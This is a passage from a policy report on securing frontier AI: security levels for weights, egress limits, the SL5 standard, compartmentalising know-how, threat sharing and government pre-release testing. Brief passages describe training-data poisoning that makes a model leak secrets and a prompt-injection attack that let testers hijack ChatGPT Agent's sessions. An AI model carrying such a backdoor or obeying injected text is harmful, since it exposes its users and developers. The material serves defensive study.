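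- **SL5** puts the weights on a completely isolated network, with supervision for everyone who enters and protection equal to that for the most sensitive Top Secret intelligence. There are eight independent layers.

SL3 also includes the 110 NIST controls that CMMC checks at Level 2. A defence supplier that applied all 110 to the servers holding its weights would meet one of SL3's several dozen requirements.

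RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. Confidential computing had much wider support, although RAND judged in 2024 that it was not ready for everyday use. Gekker and colleagues later consulted a panel that ranked it fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

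### Limiting how fast data can leave

The limit on outgoing data caused a heated debate among RAND's experts. Supporters called it an extremely useful precaution that would barely affect legitimate work, and opponents said it was ineffective and harmful.

The idea depends on the size of the file. Frontier models take up terabytes, but their answers are mostly text, which is tiny by comparison. A hardware device on the only cable out of the room can let the text through and make copying the model very slow:

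days to copy = file size ÷ (limit per second × thief's share of the traffic × 86,400).

The number 86,400 is the seconds in a day. For a hypothetical model of 2 terabytes, the times are:

| Limit on outgoing data | Thief uses all of it | Thief uses a tenth to avoid notice |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a fast link (1.25 gigabytes a second) | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 231 days |
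| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 6.3 years |

A thief can shorten these transfer times by storing each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 would cut 231 days to 58, but it would somewhat reduce the model's quality. The company would still have about two months to notice the theft, and it might have a better model by then.

The strictest limit in the table allows about 17,000 English words a second. That is plenty for employees reading a model's answers, but a thousand AI agents each writing 20 words a second would exceed it. A public chatbot serving a million people at once, at 20 words a second each, would send out about 120 megabytes a second. A service-wide limit that high would let a thief take the 2 terabytes in under five hours. The method therefore suits a model that a company uses internally much better than one it sells online.

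A limit on outbound data also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building or tampering with incoming data. A rival can still train a new model on the answers that the company's model legitimately sends out. The description of a valuable training technique may fill only 10 kilobytes, which would pass through the strictest limit in a tenth of a second.

### The SL5 standard of 2026

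RAND stated in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make it achievable. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, contributed to the draft but did not necessarily endorse it.

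The standard's web edition, updated in June 2026, contains 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. The controls come from NIST's general catalogue of security controls, with added instructions for AI. SL5 would require more than these 43. Later versions will build on the Pentagon's requirements for secret data at Impact Level 6.

The draft begins with buildings, hardware and workforce because a company cannot add them quickly. A chip designer has to include security features before the design goes to the factory. Shielding against stray radio signals should go into the walls during construction, and a vetting programme needs trained staff and legal advice before it can examine anyone. The task force wants American developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to.

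At the centre of the design are "Weight Enclaves", isolated rooms of computers that hold the most sensitive models. A wider research network surrounds them, and it has no connection to the internet either. A researcher who wants to try a new training method would work like this:

1. Any outside data goes to a separate staging area, where automated tools and sometimes people check it for attempts to corrupt a model.
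2. The researcher writes the code on the wider network, since nobody may write code interactively inside an enclave.
3. Colleagues test the code and sign it, and the enclave's computers run only signed code.
4. The results come out through a hardware limit on outgoing data.
5. If a machine needs repair, two specially vetted people go in together.

Parts of this do not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor, and that commercial chip security generally isn't designed to resist physical attacks. They also concede that the best available checks for corrupted data fail against sophisticated attackers. Each enclave must fit in one building, and any data too large for the outgoing limit has to travel between buildings on encrypted disks. That could rule out training one model across several sites.

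The draft is mainly intended for a company close to automating AI research. It argues that a model is then worth more doing research inside the company than serving customers, so the company loses less by cutting it off from the internet. But the draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and the task force's host organisation thinks that without a change of course, SL5 will probably arrive after automated researchers do, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

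The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. NIST has drafted guidance for AI data centres and took comments until 25 September 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, says the final version may appear in government contracts.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

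Training techniques, model designs and methods for running models cheaply can be worth as much as a finished model. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) calls this know-how "algorithmic insights". It cites research showing that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year without new chips.

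A thief who steals weights can use them immediately, but gets only one model, which will become outdated. A stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Techniques are therefore most valuable to a well-equipped rival state and much less valuable to a criminal gang, though a gang could sell them.

Weights sit in a few very large files, which a company can lock away. Know-how is harder to protect because it is spread across code, documents, chat messages, slides and researchers' memories, and many people need it to do their jobs. Some of it is also easy to pass on. The idea behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's language models, is short enough to give away in a casual conversation. A small idea can be as valuable as a large project, so a company can't rely on protecting only its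 largest projects.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes to this know-how, drawing on 20 experts. Most also apply to weights, but six are new:

- drawing secrets out of employees in conversation;
- learning them from former employees;
- watching or listening from outside the premises;
- watching or listening from inside;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- corrupting training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

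Experts judged several attack routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former staff. These routes need little skill because they rely on the defender's mistakes. The company's own AI tools can also leak research. For example, a coding assistant with access to all the company's code might show an engineer a technique from a project the engineer is not supposed to know about.

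The report sets out five security levels for know-how, matched to the same attackers as the levels for weights. Its main method is compartmentalisation, dividing research into separate areas so that few people know all of it.

| Level | How the company separates its research | Other typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special separation | Basic monitoring of computers and networks |
| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers |
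| 3 | Formal compartments with named members | Labelled documents, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Shielded rooms, limits on foreign travel, duty to report relationships |
| 5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment | No remote work, living quarters on site |

Measures to protect a company's know-how come on top of suitable protection for the weights, though the company may choose a lower security level for its know-how. As security increases, the burden grows faster than it does for weights, because the measures restrict people's conversations and private lives. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, which strict compartments prevent. Experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while most experts with an intelligence background thought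 them essential against states.

Some know-how is hardly worth protecting. A technique that competitors will discover within weeks needs less protection than one that could stay unique for years, and a method that the company has published is no longer secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let companies decide what to keep secret.

### Where the developers stand

No official body certifies Security Levels, and RAND wrote its lists as guidance, not as a test to pass. Statements about a company's level are therefore opinions, as are most estimates of how long it will take to reach the higher levels.

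Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave her own estimate in a May 2025 talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025). The other entries in the table come from the task force's draft, the Financial Times report of December 2026, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national programme.

| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. A few might have begun on SL4, and some were much lower | One person's judgement |
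| Financial Times, December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 | Two unnamed people, disputed by Anthropic |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | The infrastructure for SL5 needs to be ready in one to two years | One person's view of what is necessary |
| Nevo | A national effort towards SL5 would run for two to three years | One person's proposal |
| SL5 Task Force, March 2026 | SL5 available as an option by 2028 or 2029 | A project's target |

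The two estimates of present security are nearly the same, though they were made 19 months apart. Developers may have made little progress, or they may have improved while the people judging them became stricter. Anthropic's admission in August that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders is more useful than either estimate. SL3 includes protection against insiders, so the admission makes it doubtful that Anthropic was firmly at that level.

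Developers' promises have also been modest. Nevo found that, in frameworks published in 2025, Google DeepMind recommended only SL2 for some models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for comparable models. Both companies may have tightened their plans since.

### The Cathedral intrusion

Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours during an outside test in October 2026, a rare public look at one developer's defences. The agents got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists sales, human resources and IT systems among those they reached. The information included meeting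 notes, details of pay and job offers, and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service.

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), the company said that nobody had reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for outside testers. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Each side has a reason to favour its own version, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic needs its customers' trust.

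The intrusion is weak evidence about the security of Anthropic's weights, because a sensible company would store them separately from its sales records. It is more worrying for research know-how, because researchers discuss their work in chat messages, though no one has reported that these messages contained research secrets. A foreign intelligence service could also use pay and job-offer details to decide which employees to approach and what to offer them.

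This speed affects every level of RAND's scale, because RAND measured attackers by the number of skilled people they could pay, and AI agents now do some of that work. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart described how someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, which specialists had considered very difficult for AI. If a small gang can rent the equivalent of a hundred specialists, defences built for gangs will no longer stop it. Defenders can use the same tools, but Nevo expects them to adopt these more slowly because they have to test and approve them first.

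### The proposed national sprint

Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, argues that companies will not reach SL5 on their own. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a company's model for use in a war, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. Like Mitch and colleagues, Nevo also thinks competition discourages spending on security.

Nevo proposes that the White House coordinate a programme covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared security services:

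- Research agencies would pay for software with mathematically proven security properties and for chips that resist tampering.
- The government would map the supply chain for AI hardware and might stockpile critical parts.
- The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, break-ins and deception, to find weaknesses before an enemy does.
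- The Pentagon or the Department of Energy would study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, build small pilot sites and then construct full-scale ones.

The full-scale data centres alone would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them through partnerships with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The pilot sites could run finished models but not train large new ones. They could also protect a model in an emergency if its dangers became clear only after training.

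The market-failure argument justifies government spending on protection that benefits the public more than the company, such as better chips and attack tests that no private firm can imitate. It does not extend to SL2 or SL3, which guard against ordinary criminals and disloyal staff, because any company with billions in research to lose should buy that protection for itself.

Much of the expert case for SL5 comes from a small group of people. Nevo also co-wrote RAND's 2026 report on know-how and the research agenda by Gekker and colleagues. Irregular's co-founder Dan Lahav worked on both the 2024 report and the agenda. They have real expertise, but the four documents have overlapping authors, so they shouldn't be counted as independent opinions.

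### Objections to the sprint

Critics can fairly say that security on this scale would slow research. Even Thiergart, who supports SL5, thinks that government clearances are too slow for the industry, that compartmentalising information as strictly as secret programmes do would reduce productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would move to a remote site. She suggests offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach SL4 or SL5.

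Nevo proposes building the tools now and deciding later whether to use them, so that preparing for SL5 does not delay research. This works well for chips and buildings but less well for work habits, because researchers who have always worked on open networks would have six months to learn to work without them, probably during a crisis. A company would need to run at least one real project under SL5 rules beforehand to find out whether the option works.

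Others doubt that SL5 is attainable. The NSA and the CIA have both lost secret hacking tools, despite having far more experience of guarding secrets than any AI company. Reaching SL4 would still be worthwhile. A developer at that level could stop most of the operations that leading states can mount more than a hundred times a year. An attacker would then have to make the theft a national priority and commit a thousand specialists and a billion dollars, which few targets justify. The doubts about SL5 are a good reason to finish SL4 first, and to fund a feasibility study before paying for an SL5 data centre.

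The hardest objection to answer is that a government that owned the only building safe enough for a frontier model could decide who enters, what runs there and on what terms. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how far officials may go when a supplier refuses a contract term, and Anthropic did not even depend on a government building to train its models or serve its other customers. The quarterly attacks would also teach intelligence agencies how to break into the companies they buy from. Nevo would require companies to fix critical flaws quickly, which would limit how long that knowledge stays useful.

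The parts of the programme differ greatly in how much control they give the state. Tamper-resistant chips, proven software and published designs for secure buildings give the state almost no control and are among the slowest to develop, so Congress could pay for them first. Before paying for a government-owned data centre, Congress would need to settle in law who may enter, who can shut a model down, and how a company can take its model back.

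## Sharing threat information between companies and government

An AI developer can't decide how much security it needs without knowing who is trying to break in and how. Intelligence agencies have some of that knowledge. Rival developers have some too, because a foreign state that wants frontier models will probably use the same methods against several companies.

Suppose hackers try the same trick on five developers, and each has a 20% chance of noticing it. If the five warn one another, the chance that at least one notices and alerts the rest is

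1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, or 67%.

The real gain would be smaller, because developers with similar security tools tend to miss the same threats, and a warning may come too late for the first victim. It would still be a large improvement, and sharing a warning would take only a phone call.

The main US law on sharing cyber threat information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. People often call it CISA 2015, which is confusing because an agency created three years later is also called CISA. Since September 2025 the act has depended on short extensions, while government and industry have been trying to set up channels for sharing information about AI threats.

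### What the act protects

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows companies to share two kinds of information with one another and with the government for cybersecurity purposes, even if another law would otherwise forbid it. A cyber threat indicator, such as the address of a server that hackers use, helps to identify an attack or a weakness. A defensive measure, such as a rule that filters out a malicious file, detects or blocks an attack.

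A company that shares in this way gets four main protections:

- Courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit over the sharing, under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024).
- Exchanging the information with a competitor does not break antitrust law.
- Journalists, rivals and others cannot obtain it through federal or state freedom of information laws.
- State and local governments cannot use it to regulate the company's lawful activities, though it can inform their cybersecurity rules.

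In return, the company must remove personal details it knows are unrelated to the threat. Privacy was a main concern when Congress debated the act, but recent inspectors' reviews have not found companies or agencies sharing personal information in breach of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

The protection covers only the act of sharing. If a developer tells CISA that hackers got in through a server it had left unpatched for a year, its customers cannot sue it for telling CISA, but they can still sue it for neglecting the server.

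Sharing threat information is voluntary. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* protects companies from liability for choosing not to share, and the act does not authorize agencies to make contracts conditional on supplying threat indicators. The companies accepted the information-sharing clause in the Pentagon's AI agreements as a contract term. Sharing does not entitle a company to receive anything in return.

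The act does not mention AI, but this matters little for most attacks on developers, because a stolen password is the same threat at an AI company as at a bank. Distillation is harder to classify, because someone copying a model may only open accounts and ask it questions. The act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. A developer could reply that thousands of fake accounts working together are an attack on the confidentiality of its model, but this argument is untested in court, so its lawyers would be reluctant to rely on it.

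Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says the law's existing definitions could cover much of what AI needs, but that it would benefit from new ones for threats such as distillation.

### Lapses and extensions

| Date | Event | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
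| 30 September 2025 | The act expired | None |
| 12 November 2025 | The law that ended a government shutdown revived it | 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | A spending law renewed it, backdated to the first expiry | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding law extended it | 11 December 2026 |
| 8 December 2026 | The House introduced another stopgap bill | Awaiting a vote |

Cybersecurity Dive reported the first revival, and Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the backdated one. The December date comes from DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) reports that the latest bill would fund the government until 19 March and extend the act again.

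Both parties and the Trump administration support a longer renewal, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the act with the agency CISA, whose contacts with those companies during the Biden administration angered Paul.

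Matishak expects the Democrat Maggie Hassan to lead the committee when her party takes control of the Senate in January. Hassan co-sponsored a ten-year extension, so the prospects for an extension look better in 2027.

Industry is pressing Congress to act sooner. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports an appeal from 35 industry groups. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that associations of infrastructure operators want the law renewed for another ten years, citing threats from AI.

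It is less clear how much harm the lapses have done. The Congressional Research Service warns that both information exchanges between companies and the market for some security services "may collapse" without the act. Daniel saw little change in practice, but the lapses were short, and companies could reasonably expect Congress to cover them retroactively, as it did in February. Information that companies shared before a lapse also stays protected.

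Daniel thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding threat-information sharing. This would affect AI developers more than banks, which have had sharing arrangements for decades. A lawyer drafting rules for a new AI sharing body in December 2026 cannot promise its members that the antitrust protection will still exist the following spring.

Daniel favours renewing the act unchanged for a medium term, to give Congress time to update it for AI. That seems wiser than renewing it unchanged for ten years, which would give companies certainty but remove the deadline that might make Congress settle the definitions.

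### Strategic, operational and tactical information

Mitch and colleagues divide threat information into three levels, which suit different readers.

| Level | What it helps a company decide | Example | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | How much to spend on security, and against whom | A foreign state has made stealing frontier models a priority | Executives |
| Operational | Which defences to build | A hacking group approaches AI researchers through fake recruiters | Security managers |
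| Tactical | What to block or repair today | The address of a server that the group is using | Security staff |

The government is often the only source of strategic information about foreign states. Companies may know more at the other two levels, because they see attacks on their own networks and how hackers misuse their models.

According to Mitch and colleagues, interviewees said that government information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that having to deal with so many agencies caused confusion. One industry expert added that the government sends too much tactical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and too little information that would help executives make decisions.

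Mitch and colleagues attribute both findings to "interviewees" but cite only one interview for them, held on 12 March 2025. They also support the first finding with a congressional research paper from 2015. The expert's complaint is still plausible, because hackers can replace a blocked server within hours, whereas a reliable judgement that a state will spend heavily to steal a model could justify years of investment in security.

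Sending more of everything would not help. A security team with more alerts than it can read may overlook the one that matters.

Agencies can also share only the intelligence they have collected. Mitch and colleagues suggest ranking threats to AI developers higher in the framework that sets priorities for US intelligence. A mid-2026 presidential memorandum made the Director of National Intelligence responsible for prioritising intelligence on foreign AI, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technology experts in government. That task concerns what other countries are building and how they govern it, so an agency could do it well without learning which companies' models those countries plan to steal.

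### One warning, two routes

In this invented example, the NSA intercepts messages between two officers of a foreign intelligence service. The officers have broken into a small company whose software controls cooling in data centres. They plan to hide malicious code in its next update, due in nine days, to reach three American AI developers that use the software. One message includes the address of the server that will control the code. The messages are top secret because the officers would change their methods if they knew someone was reading them.

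The NSA could brief cleared staff. The act requires agencies to have procedures for the timely sharing of classified indicators (U.S. Code, *Sharing of information by the Federal Government*). One developer's head of security has the right clearance, travels to a secure room and reads the full report, but cannot take notes away. The engineers who manage the cooling software have no clearance, so the head of security cannot tell them what is wrong and can at best give a vague order, such as to delay all suppliers' updates for two weeks. An engineer who doesn't know the reason may make an exception for an update that looks urgent. The other two developers have nobody with the right clearance, so they hear nothing.

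The alternative is a declassified summary, which intelligence staff call a tearline. The name comes from reports that carried a releasable version below a printed line, so that the reader could tear it off. In this case, the reviewers remove the country, the date and the name of the cooling company, since few people outside the foreign service know about the break-in. They keep the server's address only because an analyst has also found it in commercial data. After six days, all three developers receive this:

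> Foreign hackers may try to reach AI developers through suppliers of data-centre software. Check updates before installing them, and block the address below.

Everyone at the three companies can read the summary, and their security software can block the address automatically. But the address is the only precise detail, and it becomes useless if the hackers switch to another server. A developer with 200 suppliers also cannot inspect all their updates in the three days that remain, and doesn't know that it has so little time.

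The first route therefore fails to reach the people who could act on the warning, and the second leaves out the facts they would need to decide what to do. On either route, a successful defence can also expose the source, because if three developers reject the same update on the same afternoon, the officers will wonder how the developers knew.

Mitch and colleagues describe a way to combine the routes. A lead agency sends the summary to every developer, and each one searches its records and reports back, even if it finds nothing. The agency removes the companies' names and passes the results to the intelligence services, which give further details to any company that found traces of the attack. This limits the most sensitive facts to the few who need them, but it adds another exchange of messages, which the developers in the example would barely have time for.

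Few people in industry can use the cleared route. The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reports that CISA maintained 1,991 active clearances for private-sector staff in 2024, across every industry it works with. The summary route has technical problems too. According to Mondaq, an earlier joint report by several inspectors general found that many agencies could not move information between classified and unclassified systems.

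### What inspectors found in earlier schemes

CISA's main sharing system under the act is Automated Indicator Sharing, which has passed unclassified indicators from computer to computer since 2016. It is free to join. DHS OIG's figures show how unstable it has been:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
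| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. Much of the fall occurred because one federal participant, which had supplied about 9 million items, stopped sharing. The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a cybersecurity company that joined that March and added more than 4 million items to each of the two main collections. Without it, the year's total would have been less than 2.3 million.

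It is hard to tell from these totals whether the information was useful. DHS OIG (2020) had already recommended improving the information's quality, and two years later DHS OIG found limited progress. The joint report that Mondaq describes criticised the system for sending everyone the same all-inclusive feed, which leaves each company to find the items relevant to it.

Participants' praise for the system in the inspector general's 2025 review is weak evidence that it works. The office approached 135 participants and only ten replied, all from the private sector. Those ten called the system useful and effective, but people who value a service are more likely to answer questions about it.

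CISA's threat-sharing system costs about $1 million a month to run. A year earlier, the inspector general had criticised CISA for missing information about its funding, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

The act's legal protections were in force throughout the period in the table, so fear of lawsuits can't explain why about two-thirds of the participants left. DHS OIG blames poor outreach by CISA, and the complaints about quality suggest that some companies did not find the feed worth the effort. A new channel for AI would need to offer developers something they cannot get elsewhere, or it could decline in the same way.

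### The channels for AI developers

| Channel | Run by | What it offers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Leading AI developers | Exchange of vulnerabilities, threats and information on dangerous capabilities | Covers only its members |
| AI Security Center | NSA | Threat intelligence, security testing and guidance | Grew out of work with defence contractors |
| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury | Checks on software flaws and priorities for repairing them | Deals with flaws in software, not plots against developers |
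| AI information sharing and analysis centre | Proposed, with no agreed host | Exchange of threats and good practice across the industry | Needs members who want it |

An information sharing and analysis centre is a membership body through which companies in one industry exchange threat information. Banks, electricity companies and others have had such centres for years. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI plan proposed one for AI. Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set it up, as a channel between frontier developers and national security agencies. Mitch and colleagues suggest it could begin as a special group inside the existing centre for information technology companies, which would save time and money.

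Mitch and colleagues think a sharing centre should go ahead only if developers clearly ask for one, because industry has ignored many earlier platforms. They cite a 2019 survey of organisations that use threat intelligence, in which only 17% named sharing centres or similar bodies as their main source.

The Frontier Model Forum already brings together several of the companies that such a centre would serve. In March 2025, its members announced an agreement to share information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the forum could also act as a single point of contact for national security agencies. The forum had six members when CSET made the suggestion, few enough for their security staff to know and trust one another, which makes people more willing to share. But the small membership leaves out chip makers, data-labelling firms and smaller developers, through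 which an attacker might reach the large ones.

The NSA's AI Security Center, opened in 2023, is part of a larger unit that gives defence contractors free threat intelligence and security tests. According to Horizon, the 2026 memorandum requires the center to form partnerships with willing companies to secure frontier technology, including against distillation. The partnerships could include joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff and stronger security for data centres. The center has the most direct access to secret intelligence of the four channels.

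The Treasury clearinghouse, which a mid-2026 executive order created on paper, has a different purpose. According to Horizon, its task is to work with AI companies and operators of essential services to scan software for flaws, confirm which ones are real and decide which repairs to distribute first. Repairs have to be prioritised because AI models can now find flaws faster than people can fix them. A hospital or a bank would benefit directly, but an AI developer would mostly supply information and would need another channel to learn that a foreign state was targeting its staff.

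The clearinghouse also adds another contact point for developers. A developer might already deal with the NSA, CISA's industry collaboration programme, the FBI's InfraGard network, the Pentagon's exchange for contractors and CAISI. Mitch and colleagues recommended a single lead agency and thought CISA or the NSA might be better suited than CAISI to intelligence-based work. CISA is now a weaker candidate. It lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon, and Daniel has noticed fewer alerts from it.

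The NSA is probably the best agency to exchange threat information with the few companies that foreign intelligence services most want to steal from. It collects much of the relevant intelligence itself, so it can judge quickly what it can safely release. Smaller companies would still need CISA or an industry centre, because the NSA is unlikely to have time for hundreds of them.

### Why companies stay silent

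When a company reports an attack, its engineers have to collect the evidence and its lawyers have to check it. Much of the benefit goes to others, including rivals that can use the warning without sharing any of their own.

Sharing a warning may also expose a company's commercial secrets. A description of how hackers reached a training system can reveal which chips, suppliers and software the developer uses. CSET notes that companies may be unwilling to disclose advanced capabilities for competitive reasons. A trusted intermediary can reduce this problem by removing names and unnecessary details, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so members can often guess who reported what.

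Reputation is another concern. A developer that reports three break-ins may look less secure than one that has failed to notice ten. If the reports leaked, business customers, investors and government departments choosing a supplier could draw the wrong conclusion. Many companies also hesitate to tell the government about a weakness because it might respond with an investigation or new rules. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic will not have reassured them, although that dispute concerned contract terms and not a security report.

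The act reduces some of these risks by keeping shared indicators out of public records and barring lawsuits over the sharing. It does not make companies liable for failing to share, and it cannot make them willing to. Congress could require some companies to share, an option the Congressional Research Service raises. A 2022 law already requires certain operators of essential services to report serious incidents and ransom payments. A legal duty would reduce free-riding, but companies that share only because the law requires it tend to send the minimum, as late as they can. The duty would work best for confirmed incidents, such as the theft of model weights, where a regulator can define what counts. Early suspicions are often more valuable for prevention, but companies will share them only if they trust the recipients.

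### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

Antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices, divide up a market or agree to hold back production, so company lawyers worry about any regular private meeting between rivals, even one about cyber threats. The government has taken a relaxed view of sharing cyber threat information since at least 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

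A lawsuit in September 2026 made AI companies more nervous. The Associated Press reported that month that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

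The lawsuit is poor evidence that sharing threat information is risky. The subscribers object to an alleged agreement to slow down a product they pay for, which is close to what antitrust law was written to prevent. Telling a rival about a malicious server does not slow down a product. The 2015 act would not protect the alleged agreement, because it excludes exchanges about "future competitive planning".

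The same exclusions do create difficulties for AI companies in less obvious cases:

- **A hacking method or a server's address** is clearly covered, and developers can share it while the act is in force.
- **The names of customers suspected of distillation** are riskier. The act does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists or organise a boycott, and a joint decision to cut off a customer could look like both. Developers would be safer sharing the technical signs of distillation and deciding separately whose accounts to close.
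- **The abilities of an unreleased model** may matter to everyone's security if it can break into common software. But a developer that also tells its rivals when it plans to release the model, or that it will delay the release, is discussing competitive plans.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers dangerous capabilities as well as threats, so its members may face the third case regularly. They can lower the risk by leaving launch dates and prices out of the discussion and having a lawyer attend.

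In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense because the industry has so few leading companies, and a broad exemption for "safety" could protect an agreement to limit competition. Guidance could settle many of the doubtful cases above without that risk.

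Guidance shows companies what regulators will tolerate, but private customers can still sue, as the chatbot subscribers did in the September lawsuit. Regulators cannot make courts dismiss such suits, whereas the 2015 act requires dismissal when the suits concern the sharing of threat indicators. If Congress lets the act expire, developers will lose their strongest protection for the exchanges that carry the least antitrust risk.

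## Government testing of AI models before release

Since 2024, several US developers have let government testers try their models before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the testing. No law requires companies to take part, and CAISI cannot stop a release. Showing an unreleased model to the government carries much less legal risk than discussing it with rivals, which may raise antitrust issues.

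### What the companies hand over

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

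The agreements allow testing before and after release. Companies frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, so testing only that version would measure its refusals and not the model's ability to help. That ability matters because users often find ways around refusals, and someone who stole the model's weights could train the refusals away.

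Specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. Any improvements companies make as a result are voluntary. In its May announcement, CAISI gave no minimum testing period and mentioned no duty to fix problems that testers find.

One of the few results to become public concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a web browser for its user. CAISI had early access to it in July 2025 and kept testing after the launch. Its staff found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent through text it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and let an attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. That is a good result for a voluntary scheme, although the testers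 found the flaws only after customers had started using the product.

### What a nuclear weapons scientist can check

A company can hire skilled hackers to test whether its model can hack, but it cannot test the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons in the same way, because US law treats information about their design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The company's physicists can recognise textbook material, but they would not know whether a model's detailed answer about a weapon was right, and a scientist who did know could not tell them.

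The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has such scientists. Anthropic began working with it in April 2024, in an arrangement separate from CAISI's agreements. The work went roughly like this:

1. Anthropic made a Claude model available in a Top Secret environment.
2. Government specialists questioned it and judged the answers against what they knew.
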